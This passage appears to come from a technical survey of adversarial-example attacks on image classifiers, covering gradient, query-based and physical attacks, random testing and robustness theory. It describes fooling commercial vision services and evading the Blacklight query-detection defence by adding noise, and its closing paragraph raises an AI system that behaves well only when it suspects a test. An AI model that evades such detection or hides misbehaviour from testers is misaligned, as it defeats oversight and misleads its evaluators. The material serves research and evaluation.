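The attack succeeded on every image. For the easiest wrong label on CIFAR-10, it needed an average L2 distortion of 0.17, while DeepFool, the best earlier method, needed 0.85. DeepFool repeatedly steps towards the boundary as if the network were linear. The fast gradient sign method, even with ε adjusted for each image, reached a randomly chosen label on only 42% of MNIST digits and never reached the hardest label. Under the L-infinity norm, the simple iterated attack was nearly as good as Carlini and Wagner's, and for the easiest labels on CIFAR-10 it was slightly better, with an average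 distortion of 0.0078 against 0.0092. This contradicts the paper's statement that its attacks found closer examples under every norm and on every dataset.

### AutoAttack's fixed ensemble

Running PGD requires choosing a step size, a loss and a number of restarts. Researchers testing their own defence can easily choose badly and report that a model is robust because a poorly tuned attack failed. Croce and Hein (2020) set out to remove those choices in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*.

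Auto-PGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically, so the user sets only the total number of steps. It starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at fixed points in the run. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving, it halves the step size and resumes from the best point so far.

The usual loss causes a different problem. If someone multiplies all of a network's logits by 100, every label stays the same, but the probabilities move so close to 0 and 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. Carlini and Wagner's margin loss also changes with the scale of the logits. Croce and Hein therefore divided the margin by another difference between logits, so that the scale cancels out:

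DLR(x, y) = −( Z_y − maxᵢ≠y Zᵢ ) / ( Z₍₁₎ − Z₍₃₎ )

Here Z₍₁₎ and Z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits, and DLR stands for "difference of logits ratio". One CIFAR-10 model classified 81.3% of unmodified images correctly. Auto-PGD lowered its accuracy only to 79.7% with the usual loss, but to 41.2% with a version of the DLR loss that targets chosen wrong labels.

AutoAttack combines four attacks with fixed settings. It runs Auto-PGD with the usual loss for 100 steps, then with the new loss for 100 steps towards each of nine wrong labels. It also runs FAB, the attack from *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), which looks for the smallest change that causes an error, for 100 steps towards each of nine labels. The fourth attack, Square Attack, makes up to 5,000 random trials and uses no gradients. The model fails on an image if any attack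 succeeds. Testing an image on which none succeeds takes about 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 queries.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models that had no random component. It lowered the reported robustness of all but one, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and by more than 30 for eight. The exception had originally been tested with 180 restarts of 200 steps, about 19 times as many gradient steps as AutoAttack used, and the two results differed by only 0.03 points. Combining different attacks also helped. One CIFAR-10 model still classified 89.5% of images correctly under Auto-PGD with the usual loss, but none with the new loss. Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and did not claim it was the strongest possible attack. Its settings are fixed, so it cannot exploit the peculiarities of a particular defence.

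### Scores from attacks

Carlini and Wagner's attack and PGD answer different questions. One looks for the smallest perturbation that works, and researchers usually report the average size together with the share of images on which the attack succeeded. The other measures how often an attack succeeds within a fixed limit, and its score is robust accuracy:

robust accuracy = (test inputs that the model classifies correctly and the attack fails to flip) / (all test inputs)

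Both scores overstate the model's robustness when the attack is weak, which is why Goodfellow describes published accuracies under attack as upper bounds. A single run of a smallest-change attack such as FAB estimates robust accuracy at every limit on the size of the change, whereas PGD has to run again for each limit.

A robust accuracy score means little without the norm used to limit the attack. Croce and Hein tested two ImageNet models from the same research group. One had a robust accuracy of 27.6% under an L-infinity limit of 4/255, and the other had 28.3% under an L2 limit of 3. These similar scores don't show which model is harder to fool, because the two limits allow different changes to an image. The L2 limit allows large changes to a few pixels, while the L-infinity limit allows slight changes to every pixel that together exceed the L2 limit.

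Goodfellow prefers the L-infinity norm because the norm and limit have to make it safe to assume that an altered image keeps its original label. Among MNIST digits other than 1s, the closest pair from different classes, a 4 and a 9, are 2.83 apart by the L2 norm. Random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel moves a 4 farther than that, by 4.8, but leaves it a 4. By the L-infinity norm, the noise measures only 0.3, while the closest pair from different classes is 0.76 apart. Goodfellow wants the limit to be as large as possible without changing the class, and regards the set-up as a toy game for basic research, not a model of real attacks.

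The limit on how far an attacker may change each pixel matters just as much. For one CIFAR-10 model with a random component, Croce and Hein measured a robust accuracy of 48.0% at a limit of 4/255 and 9.9% at 8/255. A limit can also be too large to be meaningful. Mądry and colleagues criticise a paper that reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7, because an attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 can turn any image uniformly grey.

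The table shows how computation affects the robust accuracy, in per cent, of two networks that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist PGD.

| Attack | Gradient steps per image | MNIST, limit 0.3 | CIFAR-10, limit 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 98.8 | 87.3 |
| Fast gradient sign | 1 | 95.6 | 56.1 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 7 | – | 50.0 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 20 | – | 45.8 |
| PGD, 40 steps | 40 | 93.2 | – |
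| PGD, 100 steps | 100 | 91.8 | – |
| PGD, 20 starts of 40 steps | 800 | 90.4 | – |
| PGD, 20 starts of 100 steps | 2,000 | 89.3 | – |
| AutoAttack | up to 1,900, plus 5,000 queries | 88.5 | 44.0 |

The AutoAttack figures come from Croce and Hein, whose copies of the networks had slightly lower accuracy on ordinary images, so the last row may not be exactly comparable. On CIFAR-10, one gradient step lowers accuracy by 31 points, the next 19 lower it by about 10, and AutoAttack lowers it by fewer than two more. Mądry's conjecture about PGD held up well there. On MNIST, the strongest part of AutoAttack was Square Attack, which lowered the network's accuracy to 88.6% without using gradients, while Auto-PGD lowered it only to 90.6%. This shows that gradients were not the best way to find that network's failures, but it does not refute the conjecture, which covered only attacks that rely on gradients.

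The number of steps doesn't fully measure an attack's effort either, because an attack with 1,000 badly chosen steps can be weaker than one with 100 good ones. Croce and Hein found that with a fixed step size, the loss usually levels off after a few steps, and that making the step small enough to avoid this doesn't improve the final result.

Robust accuracy also differs from how hard it is to find a bad input, which is what Christiano proposed to measure. The CIFAR-10 network in the table was a strong defence for its time, but it still misclassified 43.9% of test images under the fast gradient sign method. An attacker who has access to the network's parameters and doesn't mind which image it gets wrong can try one image after another, and will succeed after a little over two gradient computations on average. Without any attack, the network gets about one ordinary image in eight wrong.

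## Attacks that only see the answers

Gradient attacks require the network's parameters, and companies that sell access to a model usually keep those secret. An outsider can still submit inputs and read the answers. Each query takes time, may cost money and gives the company a chance to notice the attack, so researchers count how many queries an attack makes before it succeeds.

### Cheap evasion in polynomially many queries

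Lowd and Meek gave the number of queries a formal role in 2005. Earlier work on spam had assumed that the spammer knows the filter exactly, but their attacker knows only which features the filter might use. The attacker has one message that the filter blocks and one that it accepts, and can submit other messages to see what happens to them. A cost function a(x) measures how much worse message x is for the spammer than the ideal sales pitch. If the classifier c outputs 1 for spam and 0 for legitimate mail, the attacker's problem is to

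minimise a(x) subject to c(x) = 0

Lowd and Meek call a family of classifiers "ACRE learnable" (for "adversarial classifier reverse engineering") under a given set of cost functions if one algorithm can solve this problem for every classifier and cost function with polynomially many queries. "Polynomially many" means that the number of queries grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of features and of the space needed to write down the classifier and the two starting messages. The family is ACRE k-learnable if the algorithm always finds a message whose cost is at most k times the minimum.

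Linear classifiers are easy to evade by this standard. If the features can take any numerical value and the cost is a weighted sum of the changes, the attacker can get as close to the minimum cost as they like. They change the blocked message one feature at a time to match the accepted message until the verdict flips, then adjust the last feature they changed until the message is a known distance from the threshold. They then test how far each of the other features has to move to flip the verdict, which reveals its relative weight. The lowest-cost evasion changes only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost.

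The problem is harder for email because each word is either present or absent. Lowd and Meek proved that even deciding whether a given word can ever affect the filter's verdict is NP-complete, so no efficient general method is known. But if every changed word counts equally, attackers can still find a message that needs at most twice the minimum number of changes, without learning how the filter works. They start from the accepted message and move it towards the sales pitch, undoing every unnecessary change to the pitch and replacing two changes with one wherever they can. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) extended efficient evasion to classifiers that divide inputs into two classes, one of which fills a convex region (one without dents or holes).

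Some classifiers are hard to evade. Lowd and Meek describe one that accepts only two messages, where the attacker starts with the less useful one. Finding the other takes a lucky guess or an exponentially long search. The same is true of finding the only string on which a policy fails, if the policy's answers to other strings don't help locate it.

A polynomial number of queries can still be very large. In a simulation with filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages, the attacker submitted a median of 261,000 messages to get past a naive Bayes filter, and 6.5 million in the worst case. Limiting the attacker to the 1,000 most common words, instead of 23,000, reduced the median to 25,000 messages, but the spam needed 34 word changes instead of 23. These figures leave out the 16% of runs against naive Bayes filters in which the attacker never found a word that changed the filter's decision.

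### Attacking a copy

An attacker can also build adversarial examples on a substitute model, as Biggio's group did against PDF detectors, and hope they transfer to the target. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) extended this approach to deep networks.

Their method starts with a few images of the right kind, which the target labels. In each round, the attacker trains the substitute on all the images labelled so far and then makes a new image from each of them:

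x_new = x + λ · sign(∇ₓF_y(x))

Here y is the label that the target gave x, F_y is the substitute's output for that label, and λ is the step size, usually 0.1. The target then labels the new images. They lie in the directions where the substitute's answer changes fastest, so their labels help show where the target's boundaries are. Random noise didn't work as a source of new images.

Papernot and colleagues tested this on a digit classifier that MetaMind, an online deep-learning service, had trained for them on MNIST. They drew 100 digits on a laptop trackpad, and six rounds of doubling brought the total to 6,400 labels. The resulting substitute got only 67% of the MNIST test digits right. They then used the fast gradient method on the substitute to alter the test digits by up to 0.3 per pixel, and MetaMind's classifier got 78.7% of the altered digits wrong. When they started with 150 MNIST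 digits instead, this rose to 84.2%. Similar attacks fooled a model hosted by Amazon 96.2% of the time and one hosted by Google 88.9% of the time. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) notes that the attackers did not know what type of model either company used.

Papernot and colleagues' results suggest that the substitute's architecture affects the attack more than they conclude. They call the effect limited, but in a test on their own digit classifier, the success rate ranged from 43% to 76% depending on the substitute, and the best substitute had the same architecture as the target.

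They did not attack an ImageNet classifier. In *ZOO*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) considered the method impractical at that scale because it would need a very large substitute and a huge number of labels. Even on CIFAR-10's small photographs, their transferred examples produced the wrong label they had chosen at most 11.5% of the time.

### Estimating the gradient from scores

Chen and colleagues instead attacked the target directly, using the probabilities it returned with its labels. Their attack, ZOO, is named after zeroth-order optimisation, which uses a function's values but not its derivatives. It takes an image and the target's probabilities for every label, and calculates a loss f similar to the margin loss of Carlini and Wagner. To estimate the gradient for pixel value i, it raises that value slightly, lowers it slightly and compares the results:

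gradientᵢ ≈ ( f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ) ) / 2h

Here h is 0.0001 and eᵢ is a list of zeros with a 1 in position i. The estimate takes two queries for each value in the image. Inception-v3's input images have 268,203 values, so estimating a full gradient would take 536,406 queries.

ZOO updates only 128 randomly chosen values in each step, so it doesn't have to estimate the full gradient. On ImageNet, it also searched for a perturbation of 32 by 32 pixels and enlarged it to fit the image. With up to 1,500 steps, or about 384,000 queries, it fooled Inception-v3 on 88.9% of 150 images. Producing a specific, implausible label takes far more queries. ZOO got the network to classify a bagel as a grand piano, first succeeding at step 15,227, after about 3.9 million queries.

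Random search makes better use of the same scores. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) introduced *Square Attack*, the part of AutoAttack that uses no gradients. Under an L-infinity limit ε, the attack starts by adding vertical stripes one pixel wide that raise or lower each colour value by ε. In each step, it picks a random square and shifts each colour channel up or down by ε throughout the square. It then queries the target once and keeps the change only if the margin of the correct label has shrunk. The squares get smaller as the search goes on.

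Andriushchenko and colleagues chose squares because image networks process their input in small square patches. On ImageNet, the attack used 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries on average than the best earlier score-based attack under the same norm. Each query tests a change to hundreds or thousands of pixels, while ZOO uses two queries to test a single value.

### Searching with labels alone

If a service returns only the top label, nearly every small change to an image leaves the label unchanged. But an attacker can measure the image's distance from the boundary in any direction by moving in that direction until the label changes. Because this distance varies gradually, the attacker can search for directions that shorten it step by step. The method depends on bad inputs filling large regions, as they do in image classifiers.

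Boundary Attack (2018) was one of the first to use this idea. It starts from an image that the target already misclassifies, which can be a different picture or noise. In each step, it tries a random move along the boundary and a small move towards the original image, and keeps the result if the label is still wrong. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) calls it highly inefficient because it relies on random guesses and ignores information from earlier queries.

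HopSkipJump (2020) gets more information from each group of queries. It starts from a misclassified image and uses a binary search to find a point on the boundary between that image and the original. It then tries many tiny random changes around this point and records which ones leave the label wrong. It combines the results to estimate the direction that leads most directly away from the correct class. The attack steps in that direction, uses another binary search to find a boundary point closer to the original, and repeats.

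Xu and colleagues ran HopSkipJump on 1,000 ImageNet images against Inception-v4. Its changes to the images had an average L2 norm of 44.5 after 2,000 queries and 11.7 after 10,000. Their own attack, PARS-OPT, also uses gradients from substitute models to propose directions, which it checks against the target. With two substitutes, it reached an average of 9.9 after 2,000 queries.

These counts are already out of date for an attacker who accepts an L-infinity limit of 0.05. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, fooled ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet network, on all 200 test images with an average of 180 queries and a median of 39. Their DPAttack changes every pixel value by the same amount r, up or down, and looks for the pattern of ups and downs that flips the label at the smallest r. It tests each new pattern at the current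 best r. If the label is still wrong, the new pattern is at least as good, so one query is often enough to compare the two. Much of the saving comes from the first pattern, which the attack derives from the image's frequencies without any queries. That pattern flipped ResNet-50's label at an average r of 0.078, compared with 0.363 for random noise.

DPAttack also worked on commercial services. With the same limit, it fooled Google Cloud Vision on every image tested, using an average of 19 queries, and Tencent's image-labelling service on 75% of images, using an average of 20.

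Averages like these count only successful attacks, so they can make a weak attack look efficient. Liu and colleagues allowed HopSkipJump 5,000 queries per image under the same L-infinity limit. It succeeded on only 21% of the images, but those successes took an average of 210 queries, not many more than DPAttack's 180.

### Putting a price on queries

If a service charged $1 per 1,000 queries, the attacks on ImageNet classifiers would cost the following amounts per image.

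| Attack | What the attacker sees | Queries per image | L2 norm of the change | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO (2017) | Probabilities | Up to 384,000 | 1.2 on average | Up to $384 |
| HopSkipJump (2020) | Top label | 10,000 | 11.7 on average | $10 |
| PARS-OPT (2025) | Top label, plus two substitutes | 2,000 | 9.9 on average | $2 |
| DPAttack (2026) | Top label | 180 on average | At most 19.4 | $0.18 |

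The fall from $384 to 18 cents overstates how much attacks improved in those nine years. Changing each of ResNet-50's 150,528 input values by 0.05 gives an L2 norm of 19.4, about 16 times the average change that ZOO made. The two attacks also targeted different networks. However, DPAttack's task was harder in one respect, because it couldn't see the probabilities that ZOO used.

Multiplying queries by a price also assumes the service will keep answering. Label-only attacks submit long runs of almost identical images, which ordinary customers have little reason to do. A defence called Blacklight computes fingerprints of recent queries and raises an alarm when too many match. In a test by Liu and colleagues, it caught every HopSkipJump attack, after nine queries on average. At the assumed price, the attacker would have spent less than one cent. To continue, they might need new accounts or a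 different attack, and the price per query does not include those costs.

Liu and colleagues then added random noise to DPAttack's queries so that the fingerprints would no longer match. Blacklight had caught 76.5% of the attacks without the noise, but it caught none with the noise, and 43% of these noisy attacks succeeded within 100 queries. An attacker who knew how Blacklight worked could therefore get around it with a simple change, although it made the attack much harder for anyone who didn't.

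Transfer causes the opposite problem, because the price per query can make an attack look more expensive than it is. The 6,400 labels for Papernot's substitute would cost $6.40 at the assumed price, but the attackers used that one substitute to alter 10,000 digits, and 7,872 of them fooled MetaMind, at less than a tenth of a cent per success. An attacker who already has a similar model needs no labels and can submit a finished example as their first and only query, so a defence that looks for repeated queries has nothing to detect. The main expense is then getting or training the substitute. Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that query counts leave out this expense and that it is particularly high for ImageNet.

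### Printed and photographed examples

In the attacks described so far, the attacker sends the target a file with exactly the pixel values they chose. They have less control when the target takes its input from a camera, because printing, lighting, angle and focus all alter the image. Papernot and colleagues altered an image file of a stop sign so that a network classified it as a yield sign. They thought it conceivable that stickers or paint could do the same to a real sign.

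In 2016, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio printed adversarial photographs, photographed the prints with a phone and gave the new pictures to Inception v3. A large fraction still fooled the network. The one-step attack's changes survived better than the iterated attack's, although the iterated attack is usually stronger on image files, because iteration produces subtler patterns that printing and photographing destroy more easily. The smallest change that fools a network in an image file can therefore be too small to work after printing.

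Serban and colleagues list other physical attacks, including altering the camera and playing adversarial sounds through loudspeakers. An attacker who can reach the target only through its camera has to print and photograph every query, so even DPAttack's median of 39 queries is slow. Building the example on a substitute model avoids most of that work.

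## Why searching finds failures that random testing misses

In the linear classifier with 1,000 inputs and weights of ±0.1, an attacker who follows the gradient can shift the total by 0.5, just enough to flip the answer, by moving each input by 0.005. If coin tosses decide the directions instead, most of the changes cancel out and the total typically shifts by 0.005 × 0.1 × √1000, or about 0.016, 32 times less. The answer then flips only if all 1,000 tosses come out right, and the odds against that are about 10^301 to 1. Random changes would have to be 32 times larger, about 0.16 per input, to flip the answer one time in six.

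Menn, Feng and Lee (2022), in *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations*, tested ResNet50 on 200 ImageNet photographs. The network classified 83% of them correctly, both before and after they moved every pixel value up or down by 0.02 at random. When they instead chose the directions with 50 steps of an iterated gradient attack on the same network, its accuracy fell to zero.

### Three million tests without a failure

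If a policy fails on a share p of inputs, the chance that n independent random tests all pass is (1 − p)^n. A tester who wants to claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p needs enough tests that a policy failing at that rate would pass them all at most 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

For a failure rate of one in a million, this comes to about 3 million tests without a failure. One million tests are far too few, because a policy with exactly that failure rate would pass them all 37% of the time.

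In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) imagine a company for which one accident by its self-driving car would outweigh the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. They conclude that the company would have to test the car for at least 100 million miles. To be 95% confident that the car has less than one accident per 100 million miles, the company would need 300 million test miles without an accident. They also write that a tester who runs 2/p tests, where p is the chance of failure on each test, has a more than even chance of seeing no failure, but their formula gives 14%.

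Even 3 million tests without a failure support a claim only about the distribution the tester drew from. They are also weak evidence of how hard the policy is to attack, since 41 queries were enough to find the leaky policy's only bad string among 2^40 possible strings.

### Errors too rare to sample

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) introduces a task in which random testing finds no failures but a search finds them easily. Each input is a list of 500 numbers giving the position of a random point on one of two spheres with the same centre, one with a radius of 1 and the other with a radius of 1.3. The network has to tell which sphere the point is on. The right answer depends only on the distance from the centre, so nobody has to judge whether an altered input keeps its label.

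The researchers trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points and tested it on 20 million new ones. It made no errors, so its failure rate is probably below one in 6 million. They then ran PGD for up to 1,000 steps from random points, moving the point back onto its sphere after each step. On the inner sphere, this search found errors an average of 0.18 from the starting point. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

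A simpler network, whose output Gilmer and colleagues could write as a formula, shows how this happens. It rotates the input to get 500 coordinates zᵢ and places the point on the outer sphere if

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² > 1

where the α's are numbers that the network has learned. It never makes a mistake if every α is between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, 325 of the 500 were outside that range, but the estimated failure rate was only about 10^−20. At a billion random tests a second, finding one error would take some 3,000 years. On a random point of the inner sphere, each zᵢ² is about 1/500, so the formula averages the α's, and those that are too high make up for those that are too low. An attacker can instead choose a point that lies mostly along one axis with an α above 1.

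In this task, however, the failure rate does limit how far away the nearest error can be. Gilmer and colleagues proved that if a classifier of any kind gets a share μ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most roughly

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

Here n is the number of dimensions, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, because 99% of a normal distribution lies below the point 2.33 standard deviations above its mean. With 500 dimensions, a failure rate of 1% gives a distance of about 0.10, and a failure rate of one in a million gives 0.21. Making errors 10,000 times rarer therefore only doubles the distance.

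Almost all of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies close to its equator. Errors are farthest from other points when they are packed around one pole, but even then the error region has to stretch nearly to the equator to cover 1% of the surface. Gilmer's group trained 60 networks of three designs, and the networks' errors were about as far from other points as the theorem allows.

All these errors were on the spheres, so random testing would eventually find them. In other tasks, it may never find most of the errors. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, studied a controlled image-classification problem and found that ordinary test errors were mostly close to the true boundary between classes, where people also find the images difficult, while adversarial errors occurred almost everywhere. Restricting the search to images that the data could contain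 removed 90% of the adversarial errors, so random testing on ordinary images could not have found that 90%.

### What errors under noise imply

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue that random testing does reveal adversarial examples, provided that the random inputs are noisy enough. Take an image and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each of its values. Suppose that the classifier gets a share μ of these noisy copies wrong, and that the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, so that the errors fill a half-space. The distance from the original image to the nearest error is then

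d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

The formula does not contain the number of dimensions because only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary can move an image across it. That part has a standard deviation of σ regardless of how many values the image has.

If the classifier gets 1% of noisy copies wrong at σ = 0.1, the formula predicts that the nearest error is 0.1 × 2.33, or about 0.23, from the original image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the noise typically has an L2 norm of 0.1 × √3072, or about 5.5. A typical noisy copy is therefore about 24 times as far from the original as the predicted error. By the 3/p rule, testing about 300 noisy copies gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one error.

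Ford and colleagues tested this prediction on real networks by using PGD to search for the nearest errors of several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers. For most images, the distances were close to those the formula gives. They concluded that errors are about as close as one should expect from a network's performance in noise, and that there is no need to assume its decision boundary has a strange shape.

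The formula can still be badly wrong for a single image. One ImageNet classifier labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph as a miniature poodle, and the formula therefore predicts an error at a distance of 0.246. PGD found a "poodle" error at 0.189, but it found an error at 0.024 when the search allowed any wrong label.

Ford and colleagues also give a version that does not assume a flat boundary. For any classifier, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that at least half of the noisy copies have an error within a distance of −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ). This result applies only to the noisy copies, so the original could still be in the middle of an error-free region.

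Mądry's MNIST network, trained to resist changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, is one such exception. In Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3, it classified only 78.2% of digits correctly, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. It seems to have learned to turn each pixel black or white at a threshold, which removes small changes but not all of the larger ones that noise produces.

Where the formula holds, pushing errors farther away requires a much lower failure rate in noise. At σ = 0.1, moving the nearest error from a distance of 0.23 to 0.5 means cutting that rate from 1% to about one in 3.5 million. Confirming the lower rate for a single image would take about 10 million noisy copies.

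### Theorems about every classifier

Some researchers have asked whether any classifier could avoid adversarial examples. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, considered images whose pixel values run from 0 to 1, and a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of all possible images. They proved that, with a probability of at least

1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε)

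the classifier either gets a random image from that class wrong or can be fooled by a change with an L2 norm of at most ε. U is the highest probability density of the class, on a scale where a uniform spread over all possible images has a density of 1. If a class really were spread that evenly, a change of norm 1 would fool any classifier on 99.97% of its images, at any resolution.

Real photographs are nothing like that, because neighbouring pixels resemble each other and most possible images look like static. Even if the images in a class filled a region in which each of 150,528 values could use half of its range, U would be 2^150,528, and the theorem would guarantee nothing until ε reached about 129, a change of 0.33 to every value. Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the density of real image classes. They call the question in their title "ill-posed" because the answer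 depends on the data, the norm and the strength of the attacker.

Shafahi and colleagues also deny that high dimension alone makes the problem worse, a point Tanay and Griffin had already argued using enlarged digits. They compared digits enlarged to 3,136 pixels with CIFAR-10 photographs, which have 3,072 values. The photograph classifier was far easier to fool, even after adversarial training, and they attribute this to the greater variety of the photographs.

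Theorems of this type rely on a property called concentration of measure. In a concentrated distribution, 99% of the images lie within a small distance of any set containing, say, 1% of them. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) introduced a way to estimate from samples whether real image collections have this property. With a better estimator, *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) found that concentration on CIFAR-10 does not rule out a classifier that withstands changes of up to 8/255 per value on more than 93.7% of images. Mądry's network reached 44.0% at the same limit, and nobody knows whether a network could learn to reach 93.7%.

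Gilmer's group had reached a similar conclusion for MNIST. They constructed a set of errors that covered 1% of digits and was an average distance of 6.59 from the other digits, while the errors of an ordinary network with a 0.7% failure rate were only 1.3 away. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep-learning theory, also says that the sphere theorem probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

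Shafahi and colleagues point out that adversarial examples may exist but be computationally hard to find, so a theorem about how hard an attack is has to cover the search as well as existence. For convolutional networks, the usual type for images, *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proved that nearby adversarial examples exist when the weights are random, but did not show how to find them. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that a single gradient step finds one with a probability of at least 95%. For a typical input x of d numbers, the step's length is a constant times ‖x‖/√d, which is essentially the shortest possible.

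The proof works much like the one by Bubeck and colleagues for random two-layer networks, but it requires smooth components, which excludes ReLU, and a fixed number of layers that don't widen much from one to the next. The more important restriction is that the weights are random. An untrained network hasn't learned to give correct answers, so the result shows how easily an attacker can flip its output, but not how much of this weakness training removes.

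### Predictive but fragile features

If geometry doesn't force image classifiers to be fragile, the cause may be what they learn from the data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that photographs contain patterns that predict the label well but can be reversed by a small change to the image. The paper defines a feature as a function f that turns an image x into a number. For two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y · f(x) is positive on average. It is robust if the average stays positive when an attacker makes the worst permitted change to every image. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any useful feature, whether or not it is robust.

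In their main experiment, Ilyas and colleagues picked a random class for each CIFAR-10 training image and altered the image slightly until a standard network assigned it to that class. They changed the label to match, so an image that still looked like a dog might be labeled "cat". They trained a new network only on these images and tested it on ordinary photographs with the correct labels. It got up to 63.3% of them right, according to Menn and colleagues, while guessing would get 10%. Since the visible content of the training images was no help in predicting their labels, the network must have learned from the small alterations, and what it learned also worked on ordinary photographs.

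This account explains why random testing misses the problem. Relying on the fragile patterns improves a network's score on ordinary test images, where the patterns are intact and indicate the right label. Random noise seldom lines up with a pattern well enough to reverse it, but an attacker can use a gradient to find exactly which pattern the network uses. The account also explains why attacks transfer between networks, because different networks trained for the same task would learn many of the same patterns.

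Ilyas and colleagues accept that adversarial examples can have other causes. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) replicated the relabelling experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, but also found adversarial examples that don't use such features. They call these "adversarial bugs" and identify them by testing whether they affect four other networks that differ from the target only in their random starting weights. A sizable share of successful attacks with very small perturbations were bugs, while those with larger perturbations mostly exploited shared features.

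Bugs are also easier to undo with random changes to the image. After random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes, 95% of ordinary PGD examples kept the attacker's label, while 86% of the examples built not to transfer went back to the correct label.

Another of Ilyas's experiments has held up less well. His group rebuilt the training images using only the features of an adversarially trained network, and reported that ordinary training on these images produced a robust classifier. When Crawford and colleagues tried this, their network's robust accuracy was 2.0% at a limit of 8/255, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training.

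Menn and colleagues dispute that the patterns are meaningless to people. They averaged perturbations from 270 networks to remove the noise. Twelve volunteers who saw only the averaged perturbations picked the original image's class from 20 options about 81% of the time.

### Learning where a policy fails

Uesato and colleagues searched for failures only among situations that could arise in normal use. They tested policies that control a simulated racing car, which fails if it hits a wall, and a simulated human body, which fails if it falls over. Each test run, or episode, starts from a random track or a random standing pose. The typical body-control policy fell once in 110,000 episodes. A tester would need about 330,000 random episodes, more than the policy's entire training took, for a 95% chance of seeing a fall.

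An episode only shows whether the policy failed, and failures were too rare to guide a search. The researchers therefore used records from earlier in training, when the policies failed much more often. They trained a network on these records to predict the probability of failure from the starting conditions and the stage of training. To attack the finished body-control policy, they drew 10,000 random poses, ran an episode only from the pose with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the body fell. They did the same for the car, drawing 1,000 tracks each time.

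The table shows the median time to find one failure across five policies for each task. The times for the guided search include training the predictor.

| Task | Random testing, episodes | Guided search, episodes | Random testing, time | Guided search, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 2.7 hours | 6 minutes |
| Standing | 110,000 | 33 | 77 hours | 76 minutes |

The guided search used about 3,100 times fewer episodes for the standing task but was only 61 times faster, because training the predictor took 70 minutes. The reduction in episodes would matter more in the real world, where episodes are slow and expensive. The method also needs training records that an outside attacker is unlikely to have, and it assumes that the finished policy fails in similar ways to its earlier versions. Replaying starting poses that had caused falls during training was less reliable. It typically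 took about 10,000 episodes and found no failures for one of the five policies.

The same predictor helped estimate the failure rate through a method called importance sampling, in which the tester tries risky starts more often and then corrects for this. If risky poses make up one in 1,000 ordinary starts but half of the test episodes, they are 500 times too common, so each fall from one counts as 1/500 of a fall. To get within a factor of three of the true rate with 95% reliability, the guided method needed 15,000 episodes for the standing task, compared with 510,000 for random testing. For driving, it needed 750 instead of 11,000. If the predictor wrongly rates some starts as safe, however, the tester will rarely try them and will often underestimate the failure rate.

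### Estimating a failure rate without finding a failure

Importance sampling still depends on finding failures, and if the search finds none, the estimate is zero. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, instead tries to estimate the failure rate from a network's internal workings. It treats an attack as a random process that produces inputs, and tries to estimate how likely that process is to produce one that causes a failure, even if it never has so far.

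The failure rate on an attacker's own distribution of inputs determines how many inputs that attacker needs to try, on average, to cause a failure. Unlike a failure rate on ordinary inputs, it directly measures how hard that attack is. It doesn't measure how hard an attack would be for someone with a better way of choosing inputs.

One reason to want such an estimate is that an AI system might deliberately behave well whenever it suspects a test. If it almost never mistakes a test for real use, testers may never catch it misbehaving. But its probability of failure would be higher than that of a system with no intention of misbehaving, and a good enough estimate could reveal the difference.

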